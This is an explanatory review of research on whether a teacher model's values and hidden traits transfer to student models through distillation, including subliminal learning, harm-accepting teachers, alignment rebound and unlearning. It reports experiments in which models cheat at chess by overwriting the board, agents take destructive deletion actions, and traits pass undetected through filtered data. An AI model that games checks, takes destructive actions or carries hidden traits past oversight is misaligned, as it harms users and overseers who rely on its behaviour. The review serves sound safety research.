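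No study has changed these conditions one at a time in a larger student, so their relative importance is uncertain. Studies also differ on which training methods produce the effect. Blank and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small additions to it, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M without either.

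### From animals to values

Choosing a favourite animal, like choosing a value, has no correct answer. The student's choice is also easy to measure, and researchers can be confident that it came from the teacher.

But the experiments may partly measure how readily the student produces a word. In a comment on Cloud and colleagues' summary, a reader who repeated the owl experiment reported that the student also answered "owl" more often when asked for its least favourite animal. It did so only about 1% of the time, but the original model almost never did. The student was also more likely to pick "owl" as an example of a three-letter word. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, say that a cat-loving student never names the cat as its least favourite. In Pythia, the transfer was much stronger after openings about favourite animals than after unrelated ones such as "Two plus two is", so the student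 had not simply learned to write "dog" everywhere. None of these tests shows whether a student would act on its preference when doing so meant giving something up.

The animals were also easy cases. For their number-list experiments, Tang and colleagues chose animals that the models already tended to favour, and nothing in a base model's training discourages a fondness for dogs. But a developer may want to pass on a value that the larger model rarely expresses or has learned to resist. Nature Asia, summarising the version of the owl experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the researchers consider their traits simplistic and call for research on more complex ones. They had also failed to transfer a tendency to seek wealth.

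Dubiński and colleagues have since transferred more complex behaviour between copies of one model. In one experiment, the teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists did so on 23.5% of such prompts, a retention of about 0.25, and never after a man's name. This shows that a condition can transfer together with the behaviour it controls, so values with exceptions, such as being frank except with the bereaved, may also transfer.

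In another experiment, a teacher cheated in nearly every game against a chess program, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students that learned from its number lists cheated in 58.3% of games, while no control exceeded 7.3%, so retention was a little under 0.6. Cheating is much closer to a value than a favourite animal is, and the students had to carry it out over many steps. But both results used the teacher's probabilities for the numbers, and neither involved a larger student. The experiments with larger students cover only preferences for animals, trees and colours.

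## Do a teacher's attitudes come along with ordinary answers?

Developers usually train models on worked solutions, explanations and plans rather than lists of random numbers, and this material can reflect a teacher's attitudes as well as its knowledge. *Imprinting*, by Tang and Yen, reports the most controlled experiment on such data. Its teachers have 24 or 32 billion parameters and its students 7 or 8 billion, so it shows transfer from larger models to smaller ones. The few experiments with teachers smaller than their students, described below, have weaker controls.

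### Science answers from a teacher that accepts harm

Tang and Yen first trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to have opposite dispositions, using 22 unfinished first-person scenarios with two possible endings each. In one scenario, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. One copy learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead. During training, they also pushed each copy's internal activity towards the opposite ending, so that the copy had to learn its own ending despite the interference.

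In an earlier pilot, the researchers trained the model to agree or disagree with statements about personality. The results of such training could be misleading, because training on statements unrelated to safety or personality still produced 68% of the shift on one version of the test. The researchers therefore changed the format and added a control teacher that learned neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres. The control teacher's willingness to accept harm did not differ significantly from the original model's.

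The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each source teacher. None of the questions or answers contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students were Qwen2.5-7B (an older model from the teacher's developer), IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B.

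The main test, ManagerBench, makes a model choose between an operational goal and people's safety. In one scenario, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by using routes with a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because leading companies already used them. The harm-avoiding teacher's student listed much the same benefits and risks but chose the safer routes.

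The table shows how often each model avoided harm, in percent. Retention here is the gap between the two students divided by the gap between their teachers.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher or its student | Harm-avoiding teacher or its student | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (teacher)** | 24.9 | 56.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 58.7 | 0.88 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 51.5 | 0.75 |
| Ministral-8B | 18.9 | 34.2 | 0.48 |
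| **Mistral-Small-3.2-24B (teacher)** | 21.2 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8 | 44.3 | 0.51 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.01 |
| Ministral-8B | 10.4 | 16.4 | 0.22 |

The Qwen teachers differ by 31.4 points and their Qwen2.5-7B students by 27.7, so retention is 27.7/31.4, or about 0.88. The Granite students differ by 23.5 points, so their retention is about 0.75. Two further training runs gave smaller gaps for both students. Average retention over all three runs was about 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for Granite.

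The difference did not show in the students' scores on new science questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 36.5% to 57.9% with the harm-accepting teacher and to 56.0% with the harm-avoiding one.

The Mistral teachers had much less influence, and Tang and Yen did not establish why. Sharing a developer with the teacher was evidently not enough for strong influence, since Ministral-8B retained less from the Mistral teachers than Qwen2.5-7B did.

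#### Comparing each student with a control

Learning from the unaltered Qwen3-32B made all three students more careful. Granite's harm avoidance, for example, rose from 24.1% to 44.7%. When Granite learned from the harm-accepting teacher instead, its harm avoidance rose only to 28.1%, almost 17 points lower than with the unaltered teacher.

These controls also make it possible to calculate retention separately for each disposition:

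| Disposition | Change in the teacher (points) | Qwen2.5-7B against its control | Granite against its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting harm | −25.7 | −14.6 (retention 0.57) | −16.6 (retention 0.65) |
| Avoiding harm | +5.7 | +13.2 (retention 2.3) | +6.9 (retention 1.2) |

The students seem to have kept part of the bad disposition. They also seem to have amplified the good one, but the two higher ratios are unreliable because the harm-avoiding training changed the teacher by only 5.7 points, which is less than the difference between some repeat runs of the same student.

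The careful students also became more cautious when only property was at risk. In those scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student took the practical option 85.4% of the time, down from 93.5% before training. Its teacher had become more cautious about property too.

#### Effects on other behaviour

The teachers' attitudes had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because the teachers did not differ significantly from one another on tests of refusal. The result suggests that the students acquired a particular way of weighing risks rather than a general disregard for safety.

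Distillation made the student less like its teachers in how often it refused harmful requests. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of the harmful requests in one test. Afterwards it complied with 20.5 to 22%, whichever version of Qwen3-32B had taught it, although none of those teachers complied with more than 5.5%.

In another test, models could switch to a harmful tool when the approved one kept failing. When Granite had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, it called the harmful tool in 74.7% of the scenarios in which it called any tool, compared with 68.1% when it had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher. This difference largely disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

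Other dispositions may be harder to transfer. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports a negative result for tendencies such as checking one's own work and admitting uncertainty. Two promising early figures did not hold up when the researchers checked them.

### What carries the disposition

Tang and Yen looked for the signal in the two teachers' divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the answers and were mostly ordinary words and symbols. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

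Leaving these tokens out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen2.5-7B students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not have this effect. In the number-list experiments, the same method removed most of the transfer, so the signal in worked solutions seems to be spread across more tokens.

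Paraphrasing did not remove the signal either. The researchers had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each set. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's rewritten answers was still the more careful one. The rewrites may have stayed too close to the originals to remove the signal. Qwen2.5-7B kept more than 90% of the words at divergence positions, and about 65% were still divergence tokens in the new text.

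The disposition also reached students through on-policy distillation. Over three runs, Granite avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one, a retention of about 0.29. Retention was 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both are well below the retention from training on the teachers' answers, but the on-policy runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the method may not explain the difference.

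### Removing the disposition afterwards

A developer might discover that a teacher accepts harm too readily only after students have learned from it. Tang and Yen tried to correct such students by training them on 5,000 pairs of replies to favour the safer reply in each pair. They gave the same training to the control students, who had learned from the unaltered teacher.

| Student | Harm avoidance before | Harm avoidance after | Shortfall against control before | Shortfall after |
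|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 39.3% | 14.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 points | 7.0 points |

Both students and their controls became more careful, but the teacher's influence was still visible. Preference pairs written specifically about trade-offs between safety and operational goals left similar shortfalls, of 15.0 and 7.6 points.

Fine-tuning on safe answers alone, without a worse reply for comparison, made the students less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and compliance with harmful requests rose to at least 60% on one test. The gap between the treated students and their controls nearly disappeared, but only because all of them now accepted harm almost every time.

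The disposition was easier to weaken during distillation, by replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's. The Qwen2.5-7B student no longer differed significantly from its control once half of the answers came from the unaltered teacher. For Granite, that share had to be three-quarters.

This matters for good values as well as bad ones. A trusted teacher's disposition might survive a lot of later training, but a developer could lose much of it by mixing the teacher's answers with other models' answers.

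### Political and religious sentiment in short answers

The teacher in *Imprinting* was never told to put its attitudes into its answers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group LASR Labs, showed that teachers can also do this when told to. The researchers told Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday questions briefly while expressing a love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan.

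They then used about a hundred search patterns per subject to remove answers that seemed to refer to it. GPT-5-mini, told which subject to look for, checked the remaining answers three times, and the researchers discarded any it flagged even once. Only faint associations remained. For example, the answers written for New York kept recommending public transport as a remedy for climate change.

The team trained four models on the filtered answers:

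- Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B, which are slightly larger than the teacher and come from other developers
- another copy of Gemma 3 12B
- Gemma 3 4B

When asked for their favourite leader, place or religion, the students at first almost never named the subject, but within 300 training steps they named it consistently more often. Students from other developers were about as susceptible as the copy of the teacher. Training on clean answers did not have this effect.

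Transfer was often imprecise. Students of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin, and some students of the pro-Catholic teacher chose Eastern Orthodoxy. The researchers did not count these near misses as successes. With the stricter filter, students of the pro-Catholic teacher preferred Catholicism itself less often, but they still had a related preference.

More data might make the transfer more precise. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested this with number lists, mainly using teachers and students built from the same model. With few examples, a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that favoured lions. The teacher's favoured animal came out ahead of every alternative for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 of 16 with 40,000. In a separate test with the total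 amount of training held constant, using more distinct examples still strengthened the preference. A small trial could therefore mislead a developer about what a student would learn from the full dataset.

Readers of the LASR post questioned whether this was subliminal learning. One preferred to call it "subtle generalization", because the answers contained real clues that another model could use. A second reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 samples of the data and the text of the post with the subjects' names removed, and Claude identified three of the five subjects. In the researchers' earlier test, which provided less context, Claude identified only one of those three.

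This distinction matters for larger students because number lists depend on quirks that two models may not share, while the link between New York and public transport exists in the world, and any well-trained model can learn it. If this account is right, a larger model should be at least as good at picking up the clues. The second reader thought that the smallest student had acquired less of the preferences, which would fit, but was judging the charts by eye. The students were at most about 17% larger than their teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about large gaps in size.

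### Students of a much smaller teacher

An older study, *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), includes two wider gaps in size between teacher and student. The researchers used LLaMa2-7B to answer 52,000 general prompts, then trained LLaMa2-13B and the much larger Mixtral-8x7B on the answers. The prompts were neutral, and nobody had given the teacher a special trait.

The researchers compared the models on many measures, five of which appear below. The bias scores measure how much a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it, and zero means no bias. Toxicity is the score, out of 100, of the most toxic of 25 continuations of a provocative text, averaged across texts. Length is the average number of tokens in an answer.

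| Measure | Teacher (LLaMa2-7B) | LLaMa2-13B, before → after | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bias | 20.3 | 29.1 → 22.0 | 24.9 → 16.9 |
| Gender bias | 7.0 | 13.3 → 7.7 | 10.1 → 4.7 |
| Disability bias | 5.7 | 7.7 → 13.9 | 10.8 → 10.0 |
| Toxicity | 71.7 | 64.2 → 79.7 | 65.2 → 86.5 |
| Length | 197 | 199 → 257 | 148 → 346 |

Only some of the students' scores moved towards their teacher's without passing them, so the students did not simply inherit its character. LLaMa2-13B's age and gender bias moved this way, but its disability bias almost doubled even though the teacher's was lower than its own. Both students became more toxic than their teacher and wrote longer answers.

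LLaMa2-13B became just as toxic (80.5) after learning from Mixtral, which was originally less toxic than LLaMa2-7B, so the rise in toxicity may not be amplification of a small teacher's flaw. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work in which training on merely useful answers made models forget some of their safety training. Such forgetting could also explain why Qwen2.5-7B became more compliant with harmful requests in Tang and Yen's experiment.

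The choice of teacher mattered more for Mixtral. Its toxicity rose by 21 points after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, but by only 6 after training on its own. But the two sets of answers differed in quality and style as well as toxicity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one trait.

#### Changes in what the student prefers

The same study measured preferences by having models choose the better of two answers. Mixtral originally favoured answers from the LLaMa2 group of models 39.4% of the time. After learning from LLaMa2-7B it did so 43.8% of the time, closer to the teacher's own 47.0%. With the copy of Mixtral that trained on its own answers as the control, retention is

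(43.8 − 38.7) ÷ (47.0 − 39.4) ≈ 0.67

This is one of the few estimates for a preference passing to a much larger model, but the student may instead have become a worse judge. Mixtral's agreement with human judges also fell, from 67.3% to 57.4%, and choosing at random would give about 50%. A worse judge would pick LLaMa2 answers more often even if it had not acquired a preference for them.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also found that a model's starting point influenced its preferences more than the training data did, and suspected that changing this would take more data and longer training.

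#### Selecting the teacher's better answers

A developer can choose which of the teacher's answers to train on. In another experiment, LLaMa2-7B wrote ten continuations for each prompt, and the researchers kept the least toxic. Training on these reduced Mixtral's toxicity from 65.2 to 43.2, well below the original level of either model. Training on randomly chosen continuations raised it to 70.3. A small teacher can therefore teach a larger student to behave better than the teacher usually does, if someone can identify the teacher's better answers.

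### The student can determine the direction of a bias

Studies of models trained on their own output, where teacher and student are the same size, are also evidence that a student doesn't simply inherit its teacher's attitudes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write biased biographies and mixed them with real ones. After training on the mixture, the model recognised men's professions more accurately and women's less accurately. It recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men. Repeated rounds of such training widened the gap.

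The results reversed with GPT-4o-mini. Biased examples led it to recommend lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women. The researchers suggest that its earlier training in fairness had made it sensitive to gender bias, so the examples triggered a correction. If so, the same biased text could shift two students in opposite directions.

### A small agent that prefers to delete

The experiment closest to an upward version of *Imprinting* used agents, which are models that act by using tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained teachers on 150 tasks in which deleting something was correct. The teachers then planned harmless tasks, such as producing a report, and the researchers discarded any plan that mentioned deletion. In one pair, the teacher had 3 billion parameters and the student 8 billion.

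The researchers gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded whether their first real action was destructive. The original 8-billion-parameter model chose a destructive action 1.2% of the time. After learning from the small teacher, it did so 16.0% of the time on average, ranging from 5.2% to 22.6% across runs.

However, a control student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues explain that the teachers' short plans taught students to act at once instead of investigating first, which made a destructive first action more likely regardless of the teacher's preference. A second control, whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format, scored 6.9%. Both control teachers had 8 billion parameters, so neither properly matches the small teacher.

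The researchers also built a test in which students could investigate before acting and their actions had real effects. This largely removed the influence of the plans' format. An 8-billion-parameter student whose same-sized teacher preferred deletion still began with a destructive action in 24.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the reversible-action control. The researchers did not report this test for the small teacher and larger student.

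In an earlier and much smaller test, the trait was a preference for one file-permission command. The small teacher used this command 85% of the time, but its larger student used it no more often than before training. When the researchers reversed the sizes, the smaller student's rate rose from 10% to 55%. The test had only 20 tasks, so it is weak evidence that transfer depends on whether the teacher is larger or smaller than the student, and the deletion experiment showed no such difference.

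### The experiment that is missing

Reversing Tang and Yen's design would show much more clearly whether attitudes pass upward through ordinary answers:

1. Train copies of a model with about 8 billion parameters to accept or avoid harm. Keep one copy unaltered as a control teacher.
2. Have all of them answer the same questions, and keep only the questions that every copy answers correctly.
3. Train students from one model family on each set of answers, with sizes from 8 to 32 billion parameters and several runs of each.
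4. Repeat the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher and the 8-billion-parameter model as the student.
5. Measure retention on written choices and in a test where the students' actions have effects.

The smallest student should be a different model from the teacher, so that any loss caused by changing models can be measured before size increases. If larger students then retained steadily less of the teacher's attitudes, size would be the likely reason. If retention stayed about the same, results from larger teachers would be a better guide than they are now to what larger students learn from smaller teachers. Dong and colleagues' findings suggest also repeating the comparison with different amounts of data, because a larger student might just need more examples to acquire the same attitude.

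## Does the student's own training pull it back?

A small teacher's values may fade in a larger student because the student already has its own tendencies. The student may have learned from trillions of tokens during pretraining, while a developer might train it on only a few thousand of the teacher's answers. If pretraining left the student inclined to flatter people, a frank teacher's answers might reduce the flattery only slightly, or only until the developer trained the student on something else.

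### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and explain it through data compression. A program can use a language model to compress text by giving short codes to the tokens that the model expects and long codes to the ones it doesn't. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, the number of bits needed is about

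code length = −Σ log₂ p

so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Ordinary training minimises the same sum, apart from the choice of logarithm. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like looking for one code that keeps all of them short.

A model of limited size cannot compress everything equally well, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset closely. Ji and colleagues consider a model that has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then learns from a little new data. The new data worsens its fit to both older datasets, but by different amounts:

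worsening on alignment data ÷ worsening on pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the alignment degrades 10,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining, up to a constant factor. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

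The proof treats all the data as one collection, so it doesn't account for the order in which a real model learns. It also assumes a particular distribution of text, which the researchers consider its main theoretical weakness. If the result carries over to distillation, with the teacher's answers in place of the alignment data, the student would lose its teacher's values much faster than the tendencies it learned in pretraining.

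### Resistance and rebound

Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when a developer tries to change it, which would limit how much a student learns from its teacher. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly towards its pretraining behaviour when later training opposes its alignment. This would limit how long the teacher's values last.

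To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved a copy of each model after every third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although one difference was only 0.0002. Model size made little difference, with an average gap of 0.024 for Llama2-7B and 0.022 for Llama2-13B. The lower loss might also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

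To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples performed better at first, but they deteriorated faster once the opposite training began and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were already close to their pretraining behaviour.

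They repeated this test with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models deteriorated faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining showed the same pattern, with a stronger rebound after more pretraining. Both results suggest that a teacher's values would be less secure in a larger student. However, three sizes from one family are a small sample, and the researchers have yet to measure how much elasticity grows with size.

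The fine-tuning data in these experiments came from existing datasets or from copies of the same model, not from a smaller teacher. The rebound tests also used data that directly opposed the earlier training, but a developer who had just trained a student to be frank would be more likely to train it next on something unrelated, such as programming.

### Later evidence for and against elasticity

Unrelated training can also weaken alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from a set of 15,000. One condition used the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the model's parameters most, and another used examples with medium gradients. They measured how often attacks got harmful help from the model and how far its predictions were from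 those of the pretrained and aligned versions.

| Model | Examples | Successful attacks | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Before fine-tuning | 2.1% | – | – |
| | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 3.2% | – | – |
| | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
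| | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The examples with the largest gradients made both models less safe and brought them closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But most of these examples were questions that called for a very short answer, while the chat models tended to write long ones, so some of the movement may reflect a change of style. Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples pushed the parameters back towards their pretrained values, and found a modest effect in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

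Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of rebound. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned reply, meaning one that meets some chosen standard. A small training step changes S by an amount proportional to

S · (1 − S) · (drive + rebound)

The drive depends on whether the new training data looks more like the model's aligned replies or its other replies. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound is

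rebound = −S · A + (1 − S) · B

where A measures how concentrated the aligned replies are on a few wordings, and B does the same for the other replies. A is 1 if the model has only one aligned reply, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

Suppose a student is frank 90% of the time, and its flattering replies are spread evenly over ten wordings. If its frank replies all use the same wording, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten wordings, the rebound is only −0.08. Experiments with more and less varied safety data were consistent with this. A teacher that expresses a value in many different ways might therefore make that value more durable in its student.

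This formula has no term for pretraining. It predicts a push against whichever kind of reply dominates, so a strongly misaligned model should also rebound. A student that loses its teacher's values is therefore not necessarily returning to what it learned in pretraining.

Huang and colleagues also found that when later training had reversed a model's alignment, training it on aligned data again restored the alignment faster than it had first developed. They observed this for safety, for the tone of film reviews, and for models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples. A value that a student seems to have lost may therefore be easier to restore than it was to teach.

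### How lasting are the tendencies from pretraining?

A model's original tendencies can survive a lot of later training, even if the model doesn't always return to its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. In earlier work, two such models from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, had scored one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Gemma gave its highest score to "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom".

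The ten models followed the same pattern more broadly. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted.

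To see whether it depended on size, they compared chat versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 to 27 billion. For each word they calculated

score = ½ · (p + q) · log(q ÷ p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is about 0.35. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models, and the gap grew with the size of either model, with a single exception. This fits the idea that larger models have firmer tendencies. But the gap would also grow if larger models simply put more of their probability on a favourite word.

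*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The researchers swapped the instruction datasets used to fine-tune different pretrained models. The models' biases still depended mainly on pretraining and much less on the fine-tuning data.

These studies did not compare teachers with and without a particular trait, so we cannot calculate retention from them. Because retention compares differences, a student can keep most of its own tendencies and still retain its teacher's trait in full.

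### Unsafe behaviour that survives distillation

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested whether students kept their old behaviour after distillation, including some students larger than their teachers. In deliberative alignment, a teacher receives a request and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. The student learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. The researchers also used a separate model to remove unsafe answers from the training data.

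They tested seven teachers and six students. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. The first column of figures is its average result on three tests of whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help, and the second is its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Successful attacks on the student | Student's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 35.0% | – |
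| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.7% | 68.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.1% | 77.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 13.6% | 84.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 18.8% | 87.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 18.0% | 84.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 47.9% | 67.8% |

Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training requests, but they did not consistently produce safer students. The safest student had learned from a teacher with 8 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher produced about as safe a student as one with 70 billion. But the researchers report that the smallest teacher reduced the student's general performance by 48 to 57%.

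This is encouraging for upward transfer, because a much smaller teacher halved the rate of successful attacks. But the written policy and the filter also helped make the training data safe, and there was no control student, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the teacher's own values.

The distilled students still gave some unsafe answers, which Pathmanathan and Huang traced to the student as it was before distillation. They call this earlier version the base model, although it had already been post-trained as a chat model. A distilled student's predictions and internal activity were closer to the earlier version's when the student gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one.

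The researchers then had each student write eight answers to every request and chose the one whose internal activity least resembled the earlier version's. Across all pairs of teacher and student, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35%, depending on the test, with some loss of general performance. For the 14-billion-parameter student of the smallest teacher, the attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 8.5% on one test and from 22.2% to 15.0% on another, but rose from 9.9% to 12.4% on the third.

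These results suggest that distillation only partly replaced the old behaviour, so the student sometimes followed its teacher and sometimes its earlier habits. An average score can hide this, because a student with a middling score for frankness might be mildly frank in every answer or might switch between its teacher's manner and its own.

### A later teacher can replace an earlier one

The student's earlier training does not always persist so strongly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made chat models misaligned by fine-tuning them on one kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. They then tried to reverse this by distilling from an aligned teacher of the same size.

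In the hardest test, the training text was 800 of the harmful examples that had made the student misaligned. The student learned the aligned teacher's full probabilities at each position in that text. The table shows how often the student gave coherent but misaligned answers.

| Student | Before | After distillation on harmless text | After distillation on harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
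| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Harmful text can have this effect because soft-label distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word, not to repeat the text. If the text is "You can safely double the dose", the aligned teacher may give "double" a very low probability after "You can safely", and the student learns to do the same. In this kind of distillation, the student learns its values from the teacher, and the text affects how strongly it learns them.

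Transfer in the other direction was less complete. With Llama, misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Their students did so 71.5% of the time after soft-label distillation, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 57.6% after hard-label distillation. With the original model as the control, retention was about 0.85, 0.79 and 0.66, respectively.

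Askin and colleagues suggest that aligned teachers may have had more effect because the models had already received extensive safety training. If so, a student's earlier post-training can pull it back, as its pretraining can. This pull could help a trusted teacher when the larger model has already learned the same values.

The aligned teacher was also the student's original version, so distillation only had to restore behaviour the student had recently lost. Overwriting what a student has learned might be much harder with a smaller teacher from a different base model. Much of the harm-accepting teacher's influence survived preference training in Tang and Yen's students, so later training does not always erase an earlier teacher's values. But a developer who distils a trusted small model into a larger one, and then uses another teacher for a different purpose, should check whether the first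 teacher's values remain.

### What a student learns when it starts afresh

A pretrained student can match its teacher's behaviour while keeping abilities that the teacher never had. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper on unlearning, the attempt to remove an ability from a trained model.

A model with 100 million parameters was pretrained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a teacher of the same size was pretrained on English only. Two students, the bilingual model and one that started from random parameters, then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on text in both languages. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly.

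The difference appeared when the researchers trained all three models on Korean. The bilingual student regained its Korean quickly, while the student that had started from scratch learned it about as slowly as the teacher. An arithmetic experiment, with a teacher that had never learned multiplication or division, had the same result.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the teacher with one that had learned both languages but whose Korean they had suppressed by further training. This teacher could regain Korean quickly, so the ability was still in its parameters. A fresh student of the same size learned Korean much more slowly, which shows that distillation had copied the teacher's behavior but not most of its suppressed ability.

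For values, this means that two students could be equally frank in every test and still differ in how easily further training could make them flatterers. The pretrained student might keep an old tendency to flatter that a little training could revive. A fresh student would have no such tendency unless it picked one up from the teacher's outputs. It could still acquire hidden traits, since a teacher's full probabilities can pass on a preference that the text never mentions.

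After the study came out, a reader asked whether distillation could pass alignment from a small teacher to a larger student, which could then become more capable through reinforcement learning. A co-author replied that the results were weak evidence that this might work for outward behaviour, such as resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers, and that such behaviour might even become more robust. The co-author was less sure about deeper properties, such as whether a model has a harmful goal or is scheming, and worried that misalignment could emerge during reinforcement learning.

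### Fresh and pretrained students compared

If an untrained student learns mostly from its teacher's outputs, those outputs are the large dataset in Ji and colleagues' theory. Elasticity should then protect the teacher's values, because later training would have to pull the student away from the behaviour it learned first. If the student is already pretrained, the teacher's outputs are the small dataset, and the theory predicts that the student will lose the teacher's values first.

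A student that learns only from a small teacher may not gain the abilities that make a larger model worth building. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, a student that learned from the small teacher throughout pretraining did worse than a student with no teacher. Adding ordinary text to pretraining would help, but it would also give the student tendencies of its own. This pretraining may partly explain why larger students tend not to copy their teachers' errors, and it could also weaken the values they learn from those teachers.

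Lee and colleagues also tested a middle course, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting parameters = (1 − α) · unlearned model's parameters + α · β · random noise

Here α sets how much of the model the noise replaces, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation from the undamaged model then repaired the copy. As α rose, the suppressed ability became harder to revive, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60 to 80% of the computation.

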